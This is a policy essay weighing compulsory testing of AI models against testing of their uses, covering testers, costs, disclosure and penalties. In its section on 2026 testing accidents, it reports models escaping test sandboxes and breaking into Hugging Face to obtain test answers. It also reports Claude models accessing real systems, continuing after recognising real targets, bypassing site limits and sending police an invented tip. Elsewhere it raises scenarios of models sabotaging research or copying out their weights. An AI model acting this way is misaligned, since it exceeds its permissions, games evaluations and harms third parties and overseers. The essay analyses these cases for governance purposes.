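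Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why developers may not test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds its model is good at hacking, and can't prevent the misuse, has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it is better off not finding out. They conclude that outsiders should lead these tests, but the same incentive is also a good reason for a legal duty to test.

Their estimate of the danger has held up less well. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but two years later GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in every run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer what they call resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find and fix their own weaknesses,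 or screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

Wang and colleagues would also allow rules on the technology itself when rules on use are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and when the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They treat biological weapons as a likely candidate, and large-scale network attacks now seem to qualify too. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about how many model tests should be compulsory.

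Governments can intervene over models without such a law. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened over the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos without specific legal authority or a set threshold. A former adviser to the Trump administration, quoted there, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". OpenAI and Anthropic have since published proposals for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposals and finds that they differ sharply over whether a bad evaluation result could block a release.

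### A general chatbot that people use for medical advice

Suppose a general chatbot's terms forbid using it for medical advice, but millions of people ask it about their symptoms anyway. A testing duty based on declared use would not apply, because nobody has declared a medical use. The usual argument for testing models, that they may have dangerous capabilities, doesn't fit well either, because the harm comes from bad advice or confused users. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and say that studying models makes sense for that problem.

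The company that runs the chatbot, usually also the model's developer, is the only party that could realistically test it. It can estimate from its records how many conversations concern health, and it could run a trial with ordinary people, as the Oxford-led study did, to learn whether they make better decisions with the chatbot than without it. The law could impose this testing duty once a use becomes common, regardless of the chatbot's terms of use.

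The trial would miss uses that are rare but serious, such as questions about an overdose, unless the law treated them separately. It would also miss people who use the same model through another company's app, with different instructions and a different interface.

The argument that users who break a company's terms do so at their own risk is weaker when the company knows that many people ignore them. Rules based on the maker's intention, like those for American medical devices, also make testing legally risky. A company that tests its chatbot on patients makes it look more like a medical product, so its lawyers may prefer to ban medical use in the terms and skip the test. A duty based on actual use would remove the legal advantage of not testing.

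### An agent with another company's tools

Suppose a travel firm connects a developer's model to its customers' email, a booking system and a payment service so that the model can plan and pay for trips. The developer can test the model with sample tools and might learn how often it obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email. The developer could then retrain the model to obey them less often.

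The developer can't test every product, however. An agent's tools can be combined in more than a million ways if there are 20 to choose from, and Stoica asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when the system was certified. Short tests can mislead even with familiar tools. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may respond properly at first but go wrong after a user gradually changes the context.

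The travel firm has only one combination to test. By testing it, the firm would learn whether the agent pays the wrong hotel or sends one customer's details to another, and could fix many such faults by limiting the agent's permissions, for instance by requiring customers to approve every payment. But the firm usually can't retrain the model, and may not notice when the developer replaces it with a new version.

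Courts can sometimes work out afterwards which company was at fault. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court convicted the app's developers and did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

Wang and colleagues doubt that the fault will often be so easy to trace. Under American product law, the supplier of a component is liable only in limited circumstances, such as when the component itself is defective. Applying this rule requires a court to distinguish the component from the finished product, which is difficult once another company has fine-tuned the model and built it into something else.

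Even if both companies test carefully, they could miss faults that appear only when the travel firm's agent deals with a hotel's agent, because neither company controls both agents.

### Downloadable weights that strangers modify

People who download a model can remove its refusals and train it on a specialised subject. A rule on uses would still cover a clinic that builds an app on the downloaded model, and the clinic could test the app like any other deployer. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but an anonymous modifier in another country can ignore them.

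For deliberate misuse, then, the original developer is the only party that a law can realistically require to test. It has to test before release because, as Lawfare points out, policymakers may have no way to fix problems afterwards. The developer would have to modify the model as outsiders might and test what it can then do. Ordinary documentation of the unmodified model wouldn't show this, which supports the claim in the title of *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

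A test done before a model's weights are released would miss whatever people invent later, such as better tools or cheaper ways to retrain the model. Downloaded copies last indefinitely, so the decision to release is permanent, even though the test result behind it could be out of date within a year. The developer also can't monitor for misuse after release, as it can when a model runs on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring a notable potential safety advantage of closed models, because a developer can learn more about a user's intentions from an account's whole history than from any single request.

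Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that holding back open models achieves much, since these models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They would rather spend the effort on defences. But a few months are useful if defenders know what to expect, and a test of the model could show them which weaknesses to fix first.

### A powerful model used only inside its developer

A company can use a model for months without selling it to anyone. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and far more access. These internal models may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, and some versions comply with any request.

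The evaluator METR pressed this case in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Its argument is that tests before public release suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR describes three ways this could happen:

- Someone steals the weights and uses the model to do harm.
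- Employees misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. This could begin during training.

METR still considers tests before release necessary, but would add earlier ones, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends better security for model weights, monitoring of internal use, published policies on when to train larger models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

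The danger has since become less hypothetical. In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started to operate without human knowledge. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reports that employees of both companies said in November they feared unreleased models were too unsafe to release. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

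When the same company trains, deploys and uses a model, the choice between testing models and testing uses matters less. The company could test the model's abilities, which would show how much a thief would gain by stealing it. It could also test the model in its actual job, with the permissions it has there, to see whether it tampers with code or evades monitoring. Neither test would prevent a theft, and tests run only on the finished model would miss anything that went wrong during training.

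The harder questions are when the duty starts and how outsiders would know that it has. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's Act covers a developer's internal use of a model, while *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the Act's phrase "put into service" for the developer's "own use" can reasonably cover it. SB 53 does cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper object that the law leaves key terms undefined and gives the state only summaries of the risk. Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, because it doesn't generate the complaints, news stories and outside research that a public product does.

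*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed period has passed, perhaps ten days at first and up to 90 later. The auditor would know that the model existed and when the period had started. Models much weaker than the frontier would be exempt.

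Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be available to the public throughout that time. Public use would reveal faults that a company's own staff might miss. But if the employees in Mills's report are right, Patel's rule would press companies to release the models that are least safe to release, so it would need an exception for models that fail their tests.

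### Duties on both

A testing duty can attach to both the model and its use. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong at the model and others at the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) similarly recommends identifying risks separately for the model, the use and the context.

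If testing duties attached to both the model and its use, the developer would test for a short list of severe dangers, chosen by something like Wang and colleagues' three conditions, and for how the model generally behaves with tools. Whoever offers a product would test it for its stated use and any other use that becomes common. The developer would have to tell its customers about the model's known weaknesses and warn them before changing it.

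This should duplicate little work, because a trial with patients and a hacking test measure different things. Duplication is more likely where the line between model and system is unclear. Sun and colleagues count the trained parameters as part of the model, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records changes the model itself. Read literally, that definition could make the hospital the developer of a new model, with a duty to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. A sensible law would exempt minor changes, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since a little retraining can remove a model's refusals.

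A more serious objection is that each company will rely on the other. The developer can say it couldn't foresee every use, and the app's maker can say the model had passed its tests. American courts handle a similar problem with defective products by holding everyone in the chain of sale liable and letting them settle who pays. Wang and colleagues expect this to be slow and expensive for AI, because the companies' contributions are hard to separate.

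A testing law could reduce the problem by naming one company responsible for each test and barring either company from citing the other's test as proof that its own part is safe. The developer, for example, would be responsible for testing how often the model obeys hidden instructions, and the travel firm for testing what its agent can do with customers' money. But only a few developers supply the models that other companies build on, and unless the law prevented it, they could use their contracts to shift their testing onto smaller customers, who can't see inside the model or retrain it.

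## The argument for compulsory testing and the objections to it

Deciding which company should carry a testing duty doesn't settle whether the law should impose one. The argument for making tests compulsory has four premises:

1. Without a duty, developers will not produce or publish enough evidence about uses and dangerous capabilities.
2. The results of such tests are reliable enough to act on.
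3. The gain is greater than the cost, including any harm that the tests themselves do.
4. A legal duty to test works better than a duty to disclose.

The argument works only if all four of its claims are true. Someone who was 80 per cent confident of each, and whose doubts about them were unrelated, would be only about 41 per cent confident that all four were true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). People can therefore agree with most of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

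### What companies already do

The fullest record of voluntary testing is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. For risk assessment, which covers tests of each company's leading model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral failed.

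The grades depend on what the experts think a company ought to do, so the facts behind them are better evidence. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its leading model. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on expert red-teaming and automated tests. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. The Institute also found no sign that any of the nine had hired outsiders to check its dangerous-capability tests.

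Companies more often invite outsiders to run their own tests. The Future of Life Institute made the same comparison in November 2025 for the leading models at the time, so the two editions show how much this practice can change in about seven months.

| Company | Outside testers before release, November 2025 | Outside testers before release, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine named groups | Five named groups, plus individual red-teamers |
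| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo Research | UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Groups it did not name | Three named groups |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named groups |
| xAI | Groups it did not name | Not specified |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not in the comparison | None mentioned |

Meta improved considerably, while xAI and Z.ai got worse. The Institute relies on public documents and a company survey, and it can't verify what companies tell it. xAI's 2025 entry came from the survey, which the company did not return in 2026, so it may still use outside testers without disclosing it. Even if it does, regulators can't base decisions on evidence they haven't seen.

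The terms of access also matter. For GPT-5.5, no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access, and OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely before the testers finished. OpenAI must approve anything the testers publish about the period before release, and it has the final say over what appears in its system card. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment doesn't depend on the results.

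Some companies also use contracts to restrict outside evaluation. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that the model developer Cohere restricts benchmarking in its terms of use. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports linked the decision to benchmarking. The companies may have commercial reasons for these clauses, but requiring them to publish documents would leave the clauses in place.

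One objection with some force is that the leading developers already test heavily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again reported serious elicitation in the 2026 edition, and Meta's entry suggests that their example may have spread. But the Institute noticed that companies were publishing fuller safety plans as American and European legal deadlines approached, so they probably did some of this "voluntary" work in anticipation of the law.

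Companies can also withdraw what they offer voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The companies' reasoning is understandable, because a developer that tests thoroughly may find a problem that delays its product, while a rival that hasn't tested releases on time. Requiring every developer to test would remove that disadvantage.

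### Pressure from customers and courts

A second version of the objection is that customers and lawsuits will push the less careful companies to test. Customers might do this for specific uses. A health service could refuse to buy the symptom-checker until its maker had run a trial with patients.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the fact sheets that vendors write about AI products for public bodies, gives a reason to doubt that buyers get the information they need. It found that legal risk and competition affected what vendors disclosed. Some vendors also knew little about the inner workings of their own products, partly because they had built them on another company's model, so they could not fully inform buyers. Members of the public who download an AI app have even less power than public bodies to demand a trial.

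Lawsuits put more pressure on companies than customers do, at least after something has gone wrong. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths in which they allege chatbots played a part. Such cases give companies a strong reason to test how their chatbots respond to people in distress, but they can also discourage testing, because a record of known faults helps plaintiffs in court.

Neither kind of pressure does much to prevent network attacks. The victims are not the developer's customers, and they may never find out which model the attacker used. The damage could also exceed what the developer could pay. So in principle, the case for compulsory testing is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for specific uses.

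The leading developers publish far more about dangerous capabilities than about specific uses. None of the Index's 37 indicators covers a trial of a product with its intended users, and most American AI medical devices reached the market without a published trial of that kind. Evidence is therefore at least as scarce for uses as for dangerous capabilities, even though someone is in a position to complain about uses.

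### False assurance

Even if a duty to test produced more results, they might not be useful. Stanovsky and colleagues think that regulators should not base approval on tests before release, partly because they found unstable results when they reworded harmful requests. They also argue that nobody can trace the billions of learned correlations that produce a deep-learning model's output. Models often answer benchmark questions correctly by using patterns in the data that have little to do with the skill being tested. Regulators who don't know what causes a good result can't know when the model will stop producing it, so they would end up certifying unsafe systems.

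The Index contains some support for this worry. Alibaba's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, of the eight models with scores on HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks from Stanford University. But Alibaba failed on risk assessment because it had published little about its testing.

Such averages can also be fragile. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 both averaged 0.87, but Gemini scored zero on one of the five tests, a multiple-choice test of social bias on which random guessing would do better. The scoring program probably couldn't read Gemini's answers, and the published average evidently leaves that result out. With the zero included, Gemini's average would be 0.70, below DeepSeek's 0.80. If a law had set the pass mark at 0.8, Gemini would have passed or failed depending on whether the zero was counted.

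Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting applications into two tiers by risk, without using benchmarks. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and legal decisions, would need a human expert to oversee the system, and auditors would examine its output in use. Lower-risk ones, such as summarising tools, image generators and content recommendations, would need clear warnings or disclaimers, much as a 1960 American law requires labels on certain hazardous substances. Officials could assign an application to a tier without understanding the model inside it, which would help an agency short of specialists.

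But human oversight is a safeguard that may not work. In the Oxford-led medical trial, people with chatbots did no better than people without them, and in another study radiologists read X-rays no better with AI help. Putting an expert in charge might add little beyond formal approval. Stanovsky and colleagues recognize this and call for research into interfaces that keep experts from approving AI output without scrutiny. That research would consist largely of use-case tests.

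The lower tier, which includes image generators, is harder to defend. The Index's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Warning the person who makes such an image does not protect the person in it. Neither tier addresses network attacks, because the human overseeing the model would be the attacker.

Audits of real outputs are the best part of the proposal, and they would catch faults that no test before release could. But they come too late for harm that can't be undone and for models whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

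### Why a bad result is worth more than a good one

The main reply to Stanovsky and colleagues is that a test can be a poor proof of safety and still be a good detector of danger. Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous task. A test flags 60 per cent of the models that can do it, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that can't. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

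(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 per cent

If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5 per cent

This test misses four dangerous models in ten, but it is still useful because it seldom raises a false alarm. A flag is therefore a good reason to act, though a clean result removes only about half of the original worry. Practical tasks should raise even fewer false alarms, because a model that has taken over AISI's simulated company network can certainly take over that network, whatever shortcuts it learned in training.

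The danger that Stanovsky and colleagues describe arises when the law treats a good test result as approval of the model. A developer could advertise that its model had passed the government's test, and its customers would take fewer precautions. The law could reduce this danger by counting bad results against a model without accepting good ones as proof of safety.

A testing requirement could also make results expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information check leading developers' safety claims. Each finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, for example because the developer has changed the model.

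Use-case tests are less lopsided in this way. If the symptom-checker catches 380 of 400 emergencies among people like its intended users, the maker has fairly good evidence that the app works for that use. If it catches 200, the maker has fairly good evidence that it doesn't. One trial can cover most of such a narrow claim. The claim that a model can't help anyone attack a network covers every attacker, every tool and every future technique, so no trial comes close to covering it. The premise that tests are reliable is therefore stronger for uses than for dangerous capabilities, where it holds mainly when a test finds the capability.

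### The price of testing

Estimates of cost vary enormously because they cover different things.

| What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra at AISI's simulated network | $168 (median) |
| Payments to 1,298 participants in the Oxford-led medical trial | About £2,900 |
| The laboratory trial with 153 beginners | $1.9 million |
| An outside audit of a frontier developer, from a basic one to deeper ones | $300,000–600,000, then $1 million or more, then several million dollars a year |
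| Bringing one system or model into line with the EU's AI Act | Up to €400,000 |

The audit figures come from Brundage and colleagues. The last figure comes from *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which also cites an estimate that the Act will add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Both figures from that paper are upper estimates, and they cover all the work of complying with the Act, not just testing.

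Large developers can afford these costs. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's main duties begin, a $1 million audit costs 0.2 per cent of revenue. But if a start-up spends €500,000 building a symptom-checker, an extra 17 per cent would add €85,000, and a bill of €400,000 would nearly double the cost of the product. Some start-ups would give up, leaving the market mostly to large companies.

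Documentation has the same drawback. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that broad disclosure requirements could burden smaller actors and concentrate power in large ones. Requiring documentation instead of testing would reduce this burden but not remove it.

For the symptom-checker, the benefit depends mostly on the number of users. Suppose a trial costs £100,000 and leads to an improvement that prevents one missed emergency per 1,000 users. With a million users, the trial would prevent 1,000 missed emergencies at £100 each. With only 10,000 users, it would cost £10,000 for each one, which may still be worth paying but is harder for a small company to afford. A law could let small products start with a cheaper test and require the full trial once they have enough users, though the first few thousand users would then have less protection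 than later ones.

No similar calculation works for network attacks, because nobody knows how likely the worst ones are. Suppose six developers each spent $10 million a year on tests, for a total of $60 million. If the only benefit were a lower chance of an incident that caused $1 billion in damage, the tests would have to cut its yearly probability by 6 percentage points to pay for themselves. For a $100 billion incident, a cut of 0.06 points would be enough. Two people who agree on every fact about the tests can therefore disagree about whether they are worth the money, because one expects much bigger disasters.

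### Open models and delay

Developers that give models away can't recover the cost of testing from sales. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government to preserve access to models with downloadable weights. They argued that restrictions would leave power with a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. Some signatories sell the chips and computers used to run such models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a categorical ban on open models but wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

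One case from July 2026 supports the companies that signed. When an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, the company used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to help contain the attack. Its developer, Z.ai, had told the Future of Life Institute that it commissioned no outside tests before releasing an earlier version of GLM. A strict testing law might have kept a useful defensive tool off the market, or only delayed its release by a few weeks.

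The length of any delay would depend on the test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network took less than two days, but the laboratory trial with beginners ran for eight weeks, and its results came out the following year. If the law required a new trial like this for every model, each frontier release could be delayed for months. METR's plan, which combines quick tests for each model with large trials run separately, would be much more practical.

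Companies already face delays without such a law. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release, and later lifted the restriction. A company might well prefer a known test before release to a suspension afterward.

### Accidents during tests in 2026

Tests of hacking ability have caused break-ins. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been running an internal test of hacking skill on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, with their refusals reduced. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. OpenAI also found that the models had entered four accounts on other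 companies' services.

Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI shut down the prototype, which it had never meant to release, and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an assessment.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and the outside evaluator Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model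 released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them only in July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

When Opus 4.7 came across signs that the targets were real, it recognised this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but points out that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

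In September the company reported a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the same outside partner had built the tests in all four. An independent evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee a safe test, and when there are few evaluators, one mistake can affect several tests.

Milder cases emerged in October, from tests of everyday web tasks and from internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude models had submitted real forms and used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. On 18 July, one model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

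Anthropic considered the real-world impact of these cases minimal. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company has restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It has also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

### Whether the accidents count against a duty

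No law required these particular tests, and the two companies that ran them have more experience than almost anyone. A legal duty would produce more such tests, some of them by less experienced teams, and the harm would fall on strangers who had no part in the decision. This is a serious drawback, and most discussions of compulsory testing before July 2026 left it out.

Defenders of testing can answer that the dangerous models existed whether or not anyone tested them, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed their abilities on real systems better than any score could. Without the tests, the developers might have learned about those abilities from a customer. But testers had told the models to attack something, usually without the safeguards that protect the public. The accidents are a fair objection to testing, though releasing such a model untested would probably be worse.

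A law that requires tests would therefore also need to require that they be contained. Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. It said that checking every route to the internet before a test begins and monitoring the test while it runs might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A law could require both precautions and set a deadline for telling the victims.

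Containment also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. If the law had required a hacking test before each release, the company would have had to hold back its next model or ask for an exemption, and the regulator would have had to choose between allowing an untested model and accepting a delay of unknown length.

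Tests of specific uses are easier to run safely. A trial of the symptom-checker could give a participant bad advice, but participants can consent, and researchers can start with invented cases, as the Oxford-led team did. The cost premise is therefore fairly strong for high-stakes uses that reach many people, but weak for small products. For dangerous capabilities, money hardly matters, and the premise depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be and how well testers can contain the models.

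### Box-ticking

The main worry about requiring tests, rather than only disclosure, is that lawmakers will write today's test into the statute and companies will run only that test for years. In 2020, a law requiring a score of 60 per cent on MedQA would have looked ambitious, because no method came close. Today every leading model would pass, so the law would no longer protect anyone.

High compliance costs and heavy penalties can together make companies more likely to look for the cheapest way to satisfy a law's wording. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the AI Act's high costs encourage companies to avoid as much of it as they can, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue encourage them to obey its exact wording. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

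The standard reply is that the law should fix the question a test must answer and let the method change. For the symptom-checker, the law could ask whether people who use the app make better decisions than similar people who do what they normally would. For network attacks, it could ask how much further someone of modest skill gets into a defended network with the model than without it. Neither question is tied to a benchmark, and neither becomes easier to answer dishonestly as models improve. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with a standard process in which auditors choose the measures themselves instead of only checking the ones the company picked.

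An open question has a weakness, because a company may answer it in the easiest way. The EU's Code of Practice mentions human uplift studies only as an example, and almost a year after its publication none of the nine developers in the Index had reported one for its leading model. Signatories may have had good reasons, including cost and time, but naming a method only as an example didn't make companies use it.

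As a middle course, the law could specify the question and a few requirements for any acceptable answer. Both of the questions above would require a comparison group without the AI, since neither can be answered without one. The law could also require testers to use the version that people will get, or for dangerous capabilities the version with the fewest safeguards, and to decide in advance what result would be cause for concern. The rest of the method could change as research advances. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad answer, which they would not need if they only had to compare a score with a threshold.

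### The case for disclosure alone

Mandatory disclosure about benchmarks is a reasonable alternative to compulsory testing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that it would make strategic choices of test "legible and contestable". Academics, campaigners and competing developers could spot a stale or leaked benchmark and challenge claims that rest on it. Disclosure would cost the state very little, and rivals have the skill and motive to look closely.

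*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* goes further and advises against setting criteria or benchmarks for models before release. It recommends that regulators instead gather information strategically and concentrate on harms that are already happening. This is sensible advice about pass marks while nobody knows which tests predict harm, but it is a less convincing reason not to require tests at all, since tests are one of the main ways to gather the information.

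Outsiders can contest evidence only if it exists and they can see it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* hypothesizes, but does not show, that many of the faults it found in voluntary fact sheets would also appear under compulsory disclosure if the law required companies to answer open-ended questions about their own systems. But a company that has never tried its product on real users will answer questions about them vaguely, even if the law requires an answer.

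Too few places have required developers to test their models for experience to settle the question yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found provisions on evaluation in sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions, but only the EU and South Korea require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Of the other two binding duties, one is a kind of assessment that the European Commission carries out itself, and the other is a Brazilian judicial resolution's requirement to audit impact assessments for AI in courts.

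Disclosure should work better for uses than for dangerous capabilities. The maker of the symptom-checker can publish its whole trial for doctors, patients and rival companies to criticise. A developer can't safely publish the full record of how its model broke into a network, so the public would see a summary that almost nobody outside the company could check. Brundage and colleagues make this point about frontier developers in general, whose safety depends on details that are often rightly confidential and hard for non-experts to interpret. For dangerous capabilities, someone has to run or inspect the tests on the public's behalf.

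## Who runs the test and what a failure leads to

A law that requires tests has to specify who runs them and what happens when a model does badly. The EU has specified both for general-purpose models, but the US Congress has specified neither, although the US government has already forced one developer to withdraw its newest models from public use.

### Four kinds of tester

A developer can test its own model or pay an outside evaluator to do it. A government can license private organisations as testers, or employ testers itself.

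| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Usually the highest, for its own model | Complete | Protects dangerous details, but can also hide bad results |
| An evaluator the developer pays | Limited by the hope of another contract | High, but few organisations have it | Whatever the contract allows | The developer may control what the evaluator publishes |
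| A licensed private verifier | Depends on who chooses and pays it, and on the threat of losing its licence | New organisations would have to build it up | Set by law | Can report in confidence to the regulator |
| A government agency | Free of commercial pressure, but not of political pressure | Depends on pay and recruitment | Set by law or by agreement | Can use classified information, so the public may see little |

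Only the developer can start testing while the model is still in training, so any sensible law would keep the developer's tests and require outside ones too. The easiest way to add them is to have the developer pay an evaluator. But the developer picks the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again. A similar arrangement worked badly in Europe's old exhaust test for cars.

A licence gives a private verifier a reason to be honest even when the developer pays its fee. Suppose softening a bad result would secure the verifier another contract worth $1 million, and losing the licence would cost it $20 million in future business. Softening the result pays only if the chance of losing the licence is below 5 per cent. The regulator therefore needs skilled testers of its own to recheck enough of the verifier's work to keep that chance above 5 per cent. It also has to be willing to withdraw a licence,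 which would be hard if only three or four organisations had one.

A government could run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. Government testers can also use secret intelligence about what real attackers can do.

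That argument is much weaker for specific uses. The FDA's list of AI medical devices alone had 1,614 entries in September, and no agency could run a trial for each. Many universities and research firms already know how to run trials with patients, and they can publish the results. Private testers are therefore better suited to testing the symptom-checker than to testing for network attacks.

### What can follow a bad result

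Publishing the result is the mildest consequence of a failure, and it works when readers can act on it. If the maker of the symptom-checker had to publish a trial in which the app missed a third of emergencies, health services would not buy it. Publishing that a model is good at breaking into networks would help some defenders prepare, but criminals would also learn which model to use.

A confidential report to the government avoids that problem. Officials could warn hospitals or power companies before the model came out. But officials with no power over the release may learn about a danger they can't stop. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested a variant in which auditors would report to companies' boards and officials could still verify compliance. A board can delay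 a release within hours, but its members also have to consider the share price.

Requiring a court order to stop a release protects developers from arbitrary officials, because a judge hears both sides first. But if the government has to prove that a catastrophe is "imminent", a dangerous-capability test will rarely be enough. AISI's test on a simulated network showed that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended system, but not whether anyone was about to use it that way.

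Officials can block a release in two ways. Either the developer can release a model unless the government objects, or it must wait for the government's approval. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the developer could then release the model under the first rule but not under the second.

Fines work best against companies that skip a test or hide a result, since a developer shouldn't be punished for finding a danger and reporting it. The effect of a fine depends on the size of the company. A fine of $1 million a day would take most of the revenue of a company with $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, could treat the same fine as a minor expense. The EU caps its fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever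 is higher, so the larger company could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

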